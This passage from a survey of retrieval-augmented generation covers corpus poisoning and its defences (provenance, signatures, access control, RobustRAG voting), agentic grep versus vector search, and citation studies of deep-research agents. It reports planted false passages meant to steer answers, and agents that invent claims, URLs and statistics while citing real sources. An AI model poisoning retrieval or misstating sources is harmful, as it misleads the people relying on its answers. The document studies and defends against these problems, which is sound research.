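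In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested the effect of presentation. They had GPT-5.4 search the web for everyday questions and picked 113 pairs of retrieved pages that both appeared to support the same fact. A second model rewrote one page in each pair twice, once as plain paragraphs and once with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. GPT-5.4 then answered the questions again with everything else unchanged.

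The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), on top of an average of about 2.7. In one pair, about a rule on passport validity, the page went from no citations to three or four. Total citations did not rise, and the other page in the pair lost almost none, so the extra citations seem to have come from other sources. The effect on whether the page was cited at all was 4.5 percentage points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

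The test began after retrieval, so it cannot show whether the new format would help a page get retrieved. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) makes the same criticism of most earlier work. Retrieval probably affects citations more than format does. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) followed 468,037 citations over 90 days. Among pages of the same website, how often ChatGPT's search retrieved a page explained 32% of the variation in its citations, while the page's own properties, such as length and format, explained 2.8%.

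Chen and Koudas also found that much of the advice sold to publishers may not work. Pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages of the same website. Popular websites use these blocks more often, and AI tools cite those websites more for other reasons. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions did get more citations than other pages of the same website.

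An honest publisher's page still supports the claim, so this kind of editing harms readers less than a planted falsehood. But it makes the number of citations a poor guide to how much evidence a source contributed. The number is also unstable. When Selvam and Ghosh repeated identical runs, GPT-5.4 changed whether it cited a page 15% of the time.

### Readable but unread

People can read any passage in a text store, but no one has time to read them all. The Wikipedia store that Karpukhin and colleagues built has 21 million passages of 100 words each. At 250 words a minute and 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need about 78 years to read it once.

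Random checks are unlikely to find a few planted texts. A reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen texts from the *PoisonedRAG* store would have a 1.9% chance of seeing any of the five texts planted for a question. For an even chance, the reviewer would need to read about 347,000 texts, which would take about 5,800 hours at one minute each.

A reviewer may also read a false text and believe it. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade, although anyone could read them. They also tried three automatic filters that look for unnatural text, but the planted sentences were more fluent than genuine forum posts, so the filters would have removed the genuine posts first.

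Reviewing changes takes much less work than reviewing the whole store. If a company changes 200 documents a day and each takes five minutes to review, two or three people can do it. Reviewers can also start with the pages that the retriever returns most often. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of one system, only 54 publicly editable pages were returned for more than one question on the same topic, and a person could read those in a few days. Reviewing only these pages would miss a text aimed at one rare question, and a web page can change after the review.

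Blocking every site where the public can post is simpler. In one system, this lowered the average quality score of reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But Zhang and colleagues warn that their score is not very sensitive to the choice of sources, and blocking also removes useful first-hand accounts.

### Records and permissions

Suppose someone adds a zero to a drug's maximum daily dose in a hospital's document store. A provenance record shows where each document came from, who added it and when. The hospital can use this record to trace the change to an account and check what else that account has added. As with deletion, this works only if every passage and summary keeps a record of its source document.

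A version history keeps the old text beside the new, so a pharmacist can see what changed and restore the old text. If the retrieval log also records each passage's version, the hospital can list every answer generated with the wrong dose in the prompt and warn the people who received those answers.

A digital signature can reveal the change before anyone asks a question. The drug's manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a code from the document, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the text has changed. The altered page would fail this check. But the signature covers the whole document, so the software must check it before splitting the text into passages, and then protect those passages. A signature also can't show that what the manufacturer wrote is correct.

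Access rights can prevent unapproved changes to the store, for example by letting any doctor propose an edit but requiring a pharmacist to approve it. Zhang and colleagues note that experiments on planted documents usually assume that the attacker can write to the store, which is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. But many stores take in text from people who were never explicitly given write access. A help desk that indexes its tickets lets every customer write to the store, and a system that searches the web lets anyone with a website do so. An operator can limit the damage by labelling such text and keeping it out of answers on subjects such as drug doses.

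### Letting each passage vote

Even with good controls, some bad passages will get through. Because the knowledge is in separate passages, the system can limit how much each one influences the answer. It could not do this with facts mixed together in a model's weights. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, RobustRAG, in which the generator answers the question from each passage alone and the software then combines the answers.

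For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose the question is whether two drugs are safe together, the retriever returns ten passages, and an attacker can plant at most two. The planted passages replace the two lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving eight genuine votes.

| Genuine votes | Lead | Worst result with two planted votes for "safe" | Can the attacker win? |
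|---|---|---|---|
| 6 "unsafe", 1 "safe", 1 "I don't know" | 5 | 6 to 3 | No |
| 4 "unsafe", 3 "safe", 1 "I don't know" | 1 | 4 to 5 | Yes |

In general, if the genuine passages give the leading answer *a* votes and the next answer *b* votes, and the attacker controls *m* passages, the result is certain when

*a* − *b* > *m*

because the second answer can reach at most *b* + *m* votes. This holds whatever the planted passages contain and however much the attacker knows about the system. Altering existing passages is more powerful than adding new ones, since each altered passage can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up. The lead among the original ten votes must then be more than 2*m*.

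Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten passages, one of them planted. On 100 multiple-choice questions about news, Llama-2-7B answered 79% correctly with ordinary retrieval and 78% with voting. For 69% of the questions, they proved that no single planted passage could make the answer wrong.

Voting is harder when answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" count as different answers. The software therefore counts keywords, at most once per passage, and prompts the generator to write an answer from the common ones. Only 26 to 38% of short answers had a guarantee. The methods took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

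Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, object that counting keywords loses information. They also have the generator answer from each document separately, but they use those answers only to find the largest set of documents that do not contradict one another. The generator then reads that set together. If two sets are equally large, they choose the one with higher-ranked documents, assuming that attackers find it harder to get into the top results. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Zhang and colleagues' results support that caution, since their planted sentence was on a page that already ranked well.

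Voting also makes the store harder to correct. If nine old articles name Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive and one new page names Enrique Lores, Chriss wins the vote. An operator would have to remove most of the old articles before the correction had any effect. In the earlier example of two drugs, a vote would discard the one report of dangerous bleeding. For safety questions, it would be better to show the minority answer as well.

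The votes also need to be independent, because a press release copied to six websites would get six votes. *GuardRAG* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and removes groups of passages that look suspiciously alike, but it can mistake honest agreement for a coordinated attack. Provenance records could let the software count one vote per publisher, although an attacker could still pose as several publishers.

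### Facts spread over two passages

Voting works badly when no single passage contains the answer. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) gives the example of asking which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One passage reveals that the actress was Shirley Temple, and another describes Temple's government career. A generator that reads either passage alone should answer "I don't know". If it abstains on every genuine passage, the answer from a single planted passage wins the vote.

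Kumar tested a related method that checks passages one at a time and discards those that do not support an answer. Given the correct answer, the checking model assigned an average probability of 10% that one of the two needed passages supported it, and 56% that both together did. This is indirect evidence about voting, but Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that one passage can answer.

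They do allow the generator to read passages in small groups. If the two needed passages are at random places among ten, groups of two would put them together only one time in nine. Groups of five would do so four times in nine but would leave only two votes, so one planted passage could force a tie.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question and voting on each part, first on who played Corliss Archer and then on what position Shirley Temple held. This depends on splitting the question well. Kumar measured how well the checking model could pick out the passages needed for later steps, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.546 with the original question and 0.840 with the dataset's sub-questions, but only 0.637 with ones written by Qwen2.5-7B. The final answer is also guaranteed only if every vote is. If 69% of votes were safe from one planted passage, and the two votes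 were independent, the guarantee would cover about 48% of two-step questions.

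## When the model runs its own searches

Some questions need a second search that depends on what the first one finds. In the *Kiss and Tell* example, a system must find Shirley Temple's name before it can search for her career. A standard RAG pipeline retrieves once and then answers. In agentic search, the model writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer.

### The loop

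*Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version for a folder of PDF files. The software first gives the model a list of the files and their metadata. The model writes a search command, and the software runs it and adds the output to the model's input. The model then updates its answer and either stops or writes another command, up to a fixed number of rounds.

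The command can call any search tool, including a dense retriever. Many agents use grep, an old, simple program that prints every line matching a pattern. It needs no embeddings or index, and it doesn't rank its results. The software that runs the loop, such as Claude Code or Codex, is called a harness. It supplies the model's instructions, passes the results back and enforces the limits.

### One trail through a financial report

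Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, built a system called READ for searching long documents and tested it on the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat for 2024–25. The model can list files, show a document's headings, search for matching lines and read a range of lines. One question asked for the difference between the state's fiscal deficit and its revenue surplus. The model made eight calls:

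| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Search for "Statement of Receipts and Disbursements" | 5 matches |
| Search for "Fiscal Deficit" | 2 matches |
| Show the headings | 190 headings |
| Search for "Fiscal Deficit" again | 2 matches |
| Search for "Revenue Surplus" | 5 matches |
| Search for "STATEMENT No. 2" | 17 matches |
| Read lines 365 to 450 | 86 lines |
| Read lines 1023 to 1120 | 98 lines |

It then subtracted 18,942.94 from 48,964.89 and correctly answered 30,021.95 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), a figure that does not appear in the accounts. A dense retriever given the same question found the surplus but not the deficit, although the two are only 47 lines apart, and the generator declined to answer. The eight calls took 49 seconds and cost about 10 cents, compared with 11 seconds and 2 cents for the dense retriever.

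### Numbers without units or years

Financial tables are hard to split into passages. In the Gujarat accounts, 86.8% of the lines that contain text are table rows. Some tables are in crore and others in lakh (100,000), and only a header gives the unit. The header is typically 13 lines above a figure but can be as many as 143. If a split separates a figure from its header, the generator may misread the figure by a factor of 100.

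Tamang and colleagues counted how often this happens with ordinary splitting and with a method that looks back up to 200 lines for the unit and the year and copies them into each passage. The table shows the share of passages with figures that lacked the unit and the share that lacked the year.

| Passage length in characters | No unit, ordinary | No year, ordinary | No unit, headers copied | No year, headers copied |
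|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67.4% | 73.8% | 14.7% | 30.1% |
| 2,000 | 18.0% | 45.9% | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 | 5.4% | 40.5% | 0.4% | 27.2% |

Copying headers almost eliminates missing units in longer passages, but more than a quarter of passages still lack a year at every length. Tamang and colleagues explain that the accounts may state the year only once for a table that spans many pages. They conclude that no way of splitting the document in advance can fix this, which seems too strong, since a splitter that looked back further than 200 lines might find some of those years. An agent can solve the problem without a better splitter because it chooses which lines to read after finding the figure.

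### What READ gained

All the systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro and answered the same 51 questions. "Figures found" is the share of answers in which every figure appeared in text the system had retrieved or read.

| System | Correct | Figures found | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 58.8% | 58.0% | $0.058 |
| BM25 | 51.0% | 67.3% | $0.020 |
| BM25 and dense retrieval, with a reranker | 29.4% | 72.0% | $0.022 |
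| Agent with a dense retriever | 27.5% | 42.6% | $0.050 |
| Dense retrieval, 8 passages | 15.7% | 47.9% | $0.023 |

Retrieving 16 passages instead of 8 raised dense retrieval to 35.3%, its best result, but READ was still significantly better. The agent with a dense retriever used the same model and had the same limit on rounds as READ, so the loop alone doesn't explain READ's advantage.

READ and BM25 disagreed on 22 questions, and READ was right on 13 of them, which is close to chance. Tamang and colleagues therefore say that their results show a difference between methods with and without embeddings, but not that an agent beats ordinary keyword search. BM25 searched the same split passages as the dense retriever, so missing years can't be the main reason that dense retrieval did so badly. A more likely reason is that the accounts contain thousands of similar figures in similar rows, which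 have similar embeddings.

The test also somewhat favoured READ. READ's developers wrote the questions, and a first version with 25 questions found no significant differences between the systems. They then added questions about wide tables and later pages, which they expected dense retrieval to struggle with. They disclose this, but the exact gap may not be typical of other documents.

READ's answers also contained more figures that were missing from the retrieved text than BM25's did. Part of this may come from the measure. Taken literally, it would mark the correct answer of 30,021.95 as a failure because that figure does not appear in the accounts. But *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) found a similar pattern in a product-help system used at a company. The retrieved documents supported 82.9% of the claims in the agent's answers, compared with 95.7%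 for a system that searched once. The agent's answers were more complete, scoring 97.0% against 74.4%. GPT-4o made these judgments, and nobody checked them against human judgments.

### Grep against vector search

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with dense retrieval, which they call vector search, on 116 questions about long chat histories. They tested ten pairings of a model with a harness: their own, called Chronos, or the command-line tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The harness either put search results directly into the model's input (inline) or saved them to a file that the model had to open. Six of the pairings show the pattern, in percentages of correct answers:

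| Harness and model | Vector, inline | Grep, inline | Vector, file | Grep, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos with Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| Chronos with GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Chronos with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
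| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.2 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 68.1 |

Grep beat vector search in all ten pairings when results were returned inline, but vector search won in five when results were written to files. With grep, the switch from inline results to files lowered GPT-5.4's score in Codex from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the chat histories and the search tool stayed the same. With inline grep, Claude Opus scored 16 points lower in Claude Code than in Chronos, a larger drop than the 10 points it lost in Chronos when vector search replaced grep.

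There are two reasons to be cautious about grep winning every comparison. Chronos starts every question by giving the model the top 15 results of a vector search, so its grep runs also used vector search. In a second experiment, Sen and colleagues varied the amount of irrelevant chat. When the model could search the full history, as in the first experiment, vector search scored higher in five of the nine pairings they completed. Claude Opus in Chronos, for example, scored 89.7% with grep and 92.2% with vector search. The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results about which tool is better under what look like the same conditions.

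The task also suits grep because many answers are exact dates, counts or names in the chat. Sen and colleagues say that dense retrieval may do better where the evidence is rarely worded like the question.

### Searching the files directly

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a full set of terminal commands for searching documents, a method they call direct corpus interaction. An agent could search for one word, filter the matches by another, and open only the surrounding lines. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions and about 100,000 documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the questions correctly with these commands, at a total cost of $1,016, compared with 69.0% and $1,440 with a dense retriever. Some of the improvement may come from the Claude Code harness, which only the agent with terminal commands used.

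On 100 of the questions, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 73% with all the terminal commands, 61% with only grep and file reading, 45% with a dense retriever and 32% with BM25. Dense retrieval beat BM25 here, the reverse of the result on the Gujarat accounts. Being able to look around inside documents seems to have helped more than avoiding embeddings.

On average, the agent with terminal commands found 28.0% of the relevant documents, compared with 56.7% for the agent with the dense retriever, but it narrowed its reading to much smaller parts of the ones it found. This works well when one document settles the answer. It is riskier when another document contradicts the first, like the report of dangerous bleeding in the earlier example, because the agent may stop before finding the contradiction.

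Direct search also gets worse as the store grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the average number of calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 runs reached the limit on calls. *Dr-DCI* (2026) also reports that terminal commands become slow on large collections and often time out.

An index can prevent most of this. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026), BM25 first selects a set of files, and the agent's commands search only those. Growing the collection from 100,000 to a million documents did not lower accuracy for any of the three models tested. The system in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) checks the agent's search conditions against an index instead of scanning the text, and its accuracy stayed between 70 and 74% as the store grew from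 100,000 to 800,000 documents. But selecting files first brings back an old problem, because the agent can't find anything in a file that BM25 left out.

### Queries with AND, OR and NOT

LogicalRAG, which Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, introduced, lets the model write queries such as

(warfarin OR Coumadin) AND bleeding NOT veterinary

The query determines which passages are eligible, and BM25 ranks them. In the earlier example, BM25 gave a passage about Coumadin no points for "warfarin". An agent can fix this by adding the brand name, and anyone who reads the query can see that it did.

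Zeng and colleagues compared LogicalRAG with an agent that used both BM25 and dense retrieval. On three sets of questions about a large copy of Wikipedia, a language model judged 71.7% of LogicalRAG's answers correct and 71.6% of the other agent's. Preparing the store took 1.3 hours for LogicalRAG and 52 hours for the other agent, which spent most of that time computing embeddings.

Zeng and colleagues then removed the passages that contained the evidence. LogicalRAG gave wrong, unsupported answers to 8.3% of these questions, compared with 12.8% for the other agent. They suggest that a model can more easily recognize that evidence is missing when an exact search repeatedly fails than when a dense retriever keeps returning passages on similar subjects. LogicalRAG still answered 9.0% of the questions correctly without the evidence, so some answers probably came from parametric knowledge.

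### Where embeddings still help

On smaller collections, the agent with dense retrieval scored 80.7%, against 78.4% for LogicalRAG. Nearly all of that gap came from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. Dense retrieval also helped weaker models more. With a 4-billion-parameter model, LogicalRAG was about three points behind even on the large collection, perhaps because a weaker model is worse at choosing search terms.

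Subramanian and colleagues compared a keyword agent, which used the older Claude 3 Sonnet, with ordinary dense retrieval. The agent's answers were less correct on all five main document sets. The gap was almost zero for a paper about a blockchain and largest for Paul Graham's essays, where the agent scored 0.58 and dense retrieval 0.73. On a separate set of company financial reports, the agent did better, scoring somewhat over 30% against 24% for dense retrieval. This fits the other results, since an essay can express an idea in many ways, while a financial report repeats standard terms.

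A dense retriever can also improve when an agent controls it. A study from NVIDIA and the University of Edinburgh, also called *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), kept the same embedding model and added an agent that could search repeatedly. A standard score for ranking relevant documents near the top rose by 8.7 points, but each query took 107 seconds instead of 0.67 and used about 764,000 input tokens.

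### Replaying a trail

Tamang and colleagues call READ's log a replayable audit trail. If the accounts haven't changed, anyone can repeat the search for "Fiscal Deficit" and get the same two matches, or open lines 365 to 450 and see the same text the model retrieved. An engineer can also repeat a dense search on an unchanged index, but the scores will be the same and still unexplained.

An exact search is also informative when it finds nothing. If a search for "Coumadin" has no matches, the word isn't in the files searched. A dense retriever returns its closest passages even if none is relevant, so its results can't show that something is absent.

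An auditor has to know the tool's rules to rely on a replay. READ's search ignores the commas in numbers, so when the model types 48964.89 it finds 48,964.89, which an ordinary grep would miss. By default it also shows at most 25 matches. The text being searched may also be wrong. In one table, the program that converted the accounts from PDF put a decimal point in the cell below its digits, so an interest rate of 11.00 became 1100. Replaying the search would confirm that the model read 1100, but the auditor would have to check the original PDF to find the mistake.

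### Explaining a trail

Replaying a trail shows what text reached the model, but the log may not show why the model ran those searches or why it stopped. In the Gujarat example, the two figures are on lines 385 and 432, so the model had both after its seventh call. It then read lines 1023 to 1120, perhaps to check the figures against another table or to follow up an earlier match. Similarly, in the company system that Gupta and colleagues studied, 89.8% of the runs that found the right page continued searching afterwards.

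The choice of search words comes partly from the model's weights. Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a search service for researchers. For each new query, they calculated

traceable share = new words that appear in earlier results / all new words

Ning and colleagues found that, on average, 54% of a query's new words appeared in earlier results. They counted queries with no new words as zero, which lowers the average because agents often repeat themselves. Without the near-repeats, which made up about a third of the steps, the average is about 70%. The other words may have come from the user's question, which the logs don't include, or from the model's parametric knowledge. Even a word that appears in an earlier result may have come from parametric knowledge, and Ning and colleagues warn that a match doesn't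 prove that the result prompted the query. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents tend to alternate between substantially new queries and old ones, and suggests that learned habits probably shape their searches more than the quality of the results does.

Some agents write a reason before they search, but it may be too vague to help. In one run from Gupta and colleagues' study, the agent wrote that the user was asking about "dispatcher fields" and that it would search the documentation. In another run of the same question, it gave no reason. Even a more detailed reason could be a justification the agent made up after choosing the search.

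The argument's first premise is that people can explain why a passage was selected. This clearly holds for each grep search, since every line it returns contains the pattern. But the model now does much of the selecting, and engineers can't test it separately. Fayyaz and colleagues could test dense retrievers that way by giving them pairs of passages, but an agent's choice depends on its instructions, its harness and everything it has read so far. A test therefore needs complete runs, and a new model or harness can make the results out of date.

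### The same question, ten times

An agent may also search differently each time it gets the same question. Gupta and colleagues asked their system each of 739 questions ten times, with the same model, documents and settings. It found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. About a quarter of all pairs of runs on the same question gave answers that were not equivalent.

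They looked for the step at which each of those pairs first diverged. In 43.9% of cases it was a search, most often because one run sent more queries at the start than the other. In 18.0%, the searches were the same or nearly the same and only the answer differed. These included 185 pairs whose answers contradicted each other. For example, the search log can't show why one answer said that a certain kind of test environment "cannot be reset" and another said that it can be, with caution.

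Making the model less random reduces the variation but may not remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next token.

This variation weakens the tests for whether a passage produced an answer. If an auditor deletes a passage, asks the question again and gets a different answer, the deletion may not be the cause, because in a system like the one Gupta and colleagues studied, the answer would change about a quarter of the time with nothing deleted. The auditor could instead use the log to restore the run to the point just after the agent read the passage, then continue it ten times with the original passage and ten times with one fact changed. If the answers follow the change much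 more often than chance would explain, the passage probably influenced them. This would not show why the agent looked for the passage, and twenty partial runs for one claim would take too much computation for routine use.

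## Citations in long reports written by research agents

Many deep-research systems divide searching and writing among several agents that pass notes to one another. The agent that writes the report may therefore cite pages it never read, which makes it harder to tell whether a claim came from the cited page or the page only supports it.

### How the work is divided

Companies reveal little about how their commercial research products work inside, so the clearest evidence comes from open-source systems. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three of them: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, a report passes through four stages:

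1. A planner turns the user's request into an outline.
2. Researchers each take part of the plan and run searches. For each query, a commercial search service returns extracts from three pages and a short answer that summarises them.
3. Each researcher writes a note of about a page, with its own numbered sources.
4. A writer, which Hirsch and colleagues call the orchestrator, assembles the report from the notes. It can also request a list of the titles and addresses of all the pages the researchers found.

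The notes save the writer from reading everything. In *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, the company's own system processed about 779,000 tokens of input for each report and produced about 8,800 tokens of output.

AI-Q's writer receives the notes and some of the extracts, but not the full pages. It also has to renumber the sources, because source 3 in one note is a different page from source 3 in another. MS-Agent gives each note a code, and its final reports sometimes cite these codes, which are useless to a reader, instead of web pages.

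### A claim about the Space Force

One AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force planned to put data about objects near the Moon into shared databases. It cited three real articles, none of which mentions such a plan. Hirsch and colleagues traced the claim back through the system:

| Stage | What it wrote | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search service | A new office will share tracking data with NASA and allies, and the data will go into joint databases | It invented the data-sharing plans |
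| Researcher | The office will put the data into joint databases for military and civilian users | It repeated the claim and attached two articles |
| Writer | The Space Force plans to add tracking data to shared databases | It repeated the claim and cited three articles |

The researcher and the writer both reported their inputs accurately, so comparing the report with the notes would not reveal the error, and someone has to open the articles to find it.

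Rewriting can also make a fabrication harder to notice. In another case, a researcher made up a procedure for scheduling Google's Kubernetes service, including commands that don't exist. The writer condensed this into a general statement that such scheduling is possible and kept the link to Google's documentation. The rewrite removed the commands, which an engineer might have recognized as false.

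Links to sources can also be missing when the information is sound. One researcher wrote that an investment by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The note cited only a press release that doesn't contain the percentage, which came from two other documents. In another report, the writer described Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 policy on its major holdings but dropped the link to the shareholder letter the researcher had cited.

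The writer may also add details from memory. A sentence about Japanese consumers and food safety contained details that were in none of the writer's inputs, although the cited page discusses some of them. Those details probably came from parametric knowledge, which would make the citation post-rationalised. Auditors with a complete log can check for this without deleting or altering any passages. If a detail is on the cited page but in nothing the writer received, the writer can't have taken it from that page during that run.

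### Which stage makes the mistakes

To find errors like these on a larger scale, Hirsch and colleagues compared each stage's output with its input. For each sentence, GPT-5 mini copied the passages in the input that supported it. It then checked whether those passages had citations and whether the sentence kept them. A sentence failed if the input did not fully support it, if it relied on uncited input, or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

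They used 20 research questions and sampled up to 200 sentences or extracts from each stage. The table shows the share with a mistake.

| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summaries of search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | none | 61.6% | none |
| Final writer | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

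The stages that worked from a single page made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's summaries, which each combine several pages, did much worse. But the models also differ. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 for writing and a much smaller model for research, while TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a stage from that of its model.

They then found that the cited pages supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. For each unsupported sentence, they started with the writer and worked backwards until they found a stage where a mistake had occurred. In AI-Q, they attributed 84.7% of the errors to the writer and 14.8% to the researchers.

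The writer accounts for 84.7% of the errors even though AI-Q's researchers made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because much of what the researchers write never reaches the report, and partly because the search for each error's source stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher misreads a page and the writer then drops the citation, the error is attributed only to the writer. A perfect writer therefore wouldn't necessarily remove 84.7% of the errors, because some sentences would still contain a researcher's mistake.

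About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were statements that the stage's input did not fully support. In TrajectoryKit's final reports the share was 95%, and the writer often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Most of the other errors were missing or incomplete citations, which are less harmful because the statement may still be true.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One removed the researchers' notes and left the writer with only the extracts, and the other told the writer not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to about 70% without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the gains may be partly due to chance.

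The instruction also reduced sentences with no citation from 48% to 13% of the writer's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of other citation errors must have risen from about 22% to 47%. The writer seems to have added more links without making sure they covered the whole sentence.

These results depend on GPT-5 mini's judgments. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, it agreed with them 76% of the time.

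### Addresses that never existed

Sometimes there is no cited page to check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to research questions. Their software requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed. If it found no copy, Rao and colleagues counted the address as hallucinated.

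| System | Addresses that failed | Failed and never archived |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with web search, combined | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent URLs more often than ordinary search models do. That conclusion rests almost entirely on Gemini, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' URLs. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate of invented URLs than the search models overall. The archive used to check the URLs also lacks many real pages, so some of the URLs counted as "hallucinated" may have existed.

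A small tool called urlhealth lets a model check links and correct bad ones before it finishes its answer. In a test with 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those final figures look somewhat optimistic. A more detailed breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably hallucinated, although this may include addresses the model proposed and later removed. The tool also couldn't classify 10 to 20% of addresses, often because a website blocked it. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. The tool also depends on the model acting on its warnings, and the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected.

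A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. If a model replaces a dead link after writing a sentence, the new citation is post-rationalised. A simpler safeguard, which Rao and colleagues suggest for future systems, is to let the writer cite only addresses in the log of pages the system opened. This would prevent invented addresses, though real pages could still disappear later.

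### How often the pages support the report

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial research agents on 100 questions written by specialists in 22 fields. A language model extracted each statement that had a link and judged whether the linked page supported it. The pages supported 90.2% of Perplexity's cited statements, 83.6% of Grok's, 81.4% of Gemini's and 78.0% of OpenAI's. Rao and colleagues give the benchmark's range as 78 to 94%, but the top figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search, which is not a research agent. Another search model scored only 39%.

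These rates leave out statements without a link. On 50 of the same questions, Hirsch and colleagues found that 87.6% of AI-Q's citations were good, but only 64.5% of the sentences that needed support had it. In *DREAM* (2026), two open-source agents scored below 5 out of 100 for citations, mainly because they rarely linked claims to sources. One of them still had the highest factuality score of the three agents tested.

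*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found lower support rates. For each of 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 76.8%, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%.

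Part of the difference from Du and colleagues' results probably comes from the scoring. If a paragraph had one link at the end, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the unlinked sentences before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. They also counted uncertain cases as failures.

More searching made the results worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to combine. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The direction of the change is fairly consistent, but some of the samples may be small. Opus 4.6's support rate with 50 calls, for example, is the percentage that 30 supported claims out of 49 would give. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones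 may do better.

For *DRACO*, experts wrote a list of criteria for each of 100 tasks, and about five per task concern whether the report cites the right primary sources. Perplexity's system scored highest on these, with 64.6% of the available points, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with web search at 56.2%. These percentages are weighted scores, not the share of citations that supported their claims.

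Perplexity wrote the benchmark that its own system won, so its result calls for caution. But it chose tasks that had disappointed its users and revised any task on which its system scored above 90%, which should have made the test harder for that system. The choice of judge has a larger effect on the absolute scores. One version of Perplexity's system scored 70.3% overall with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 43.3% with GPT-5.2, but ranked second with both.

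### Linking each claim to its evidence

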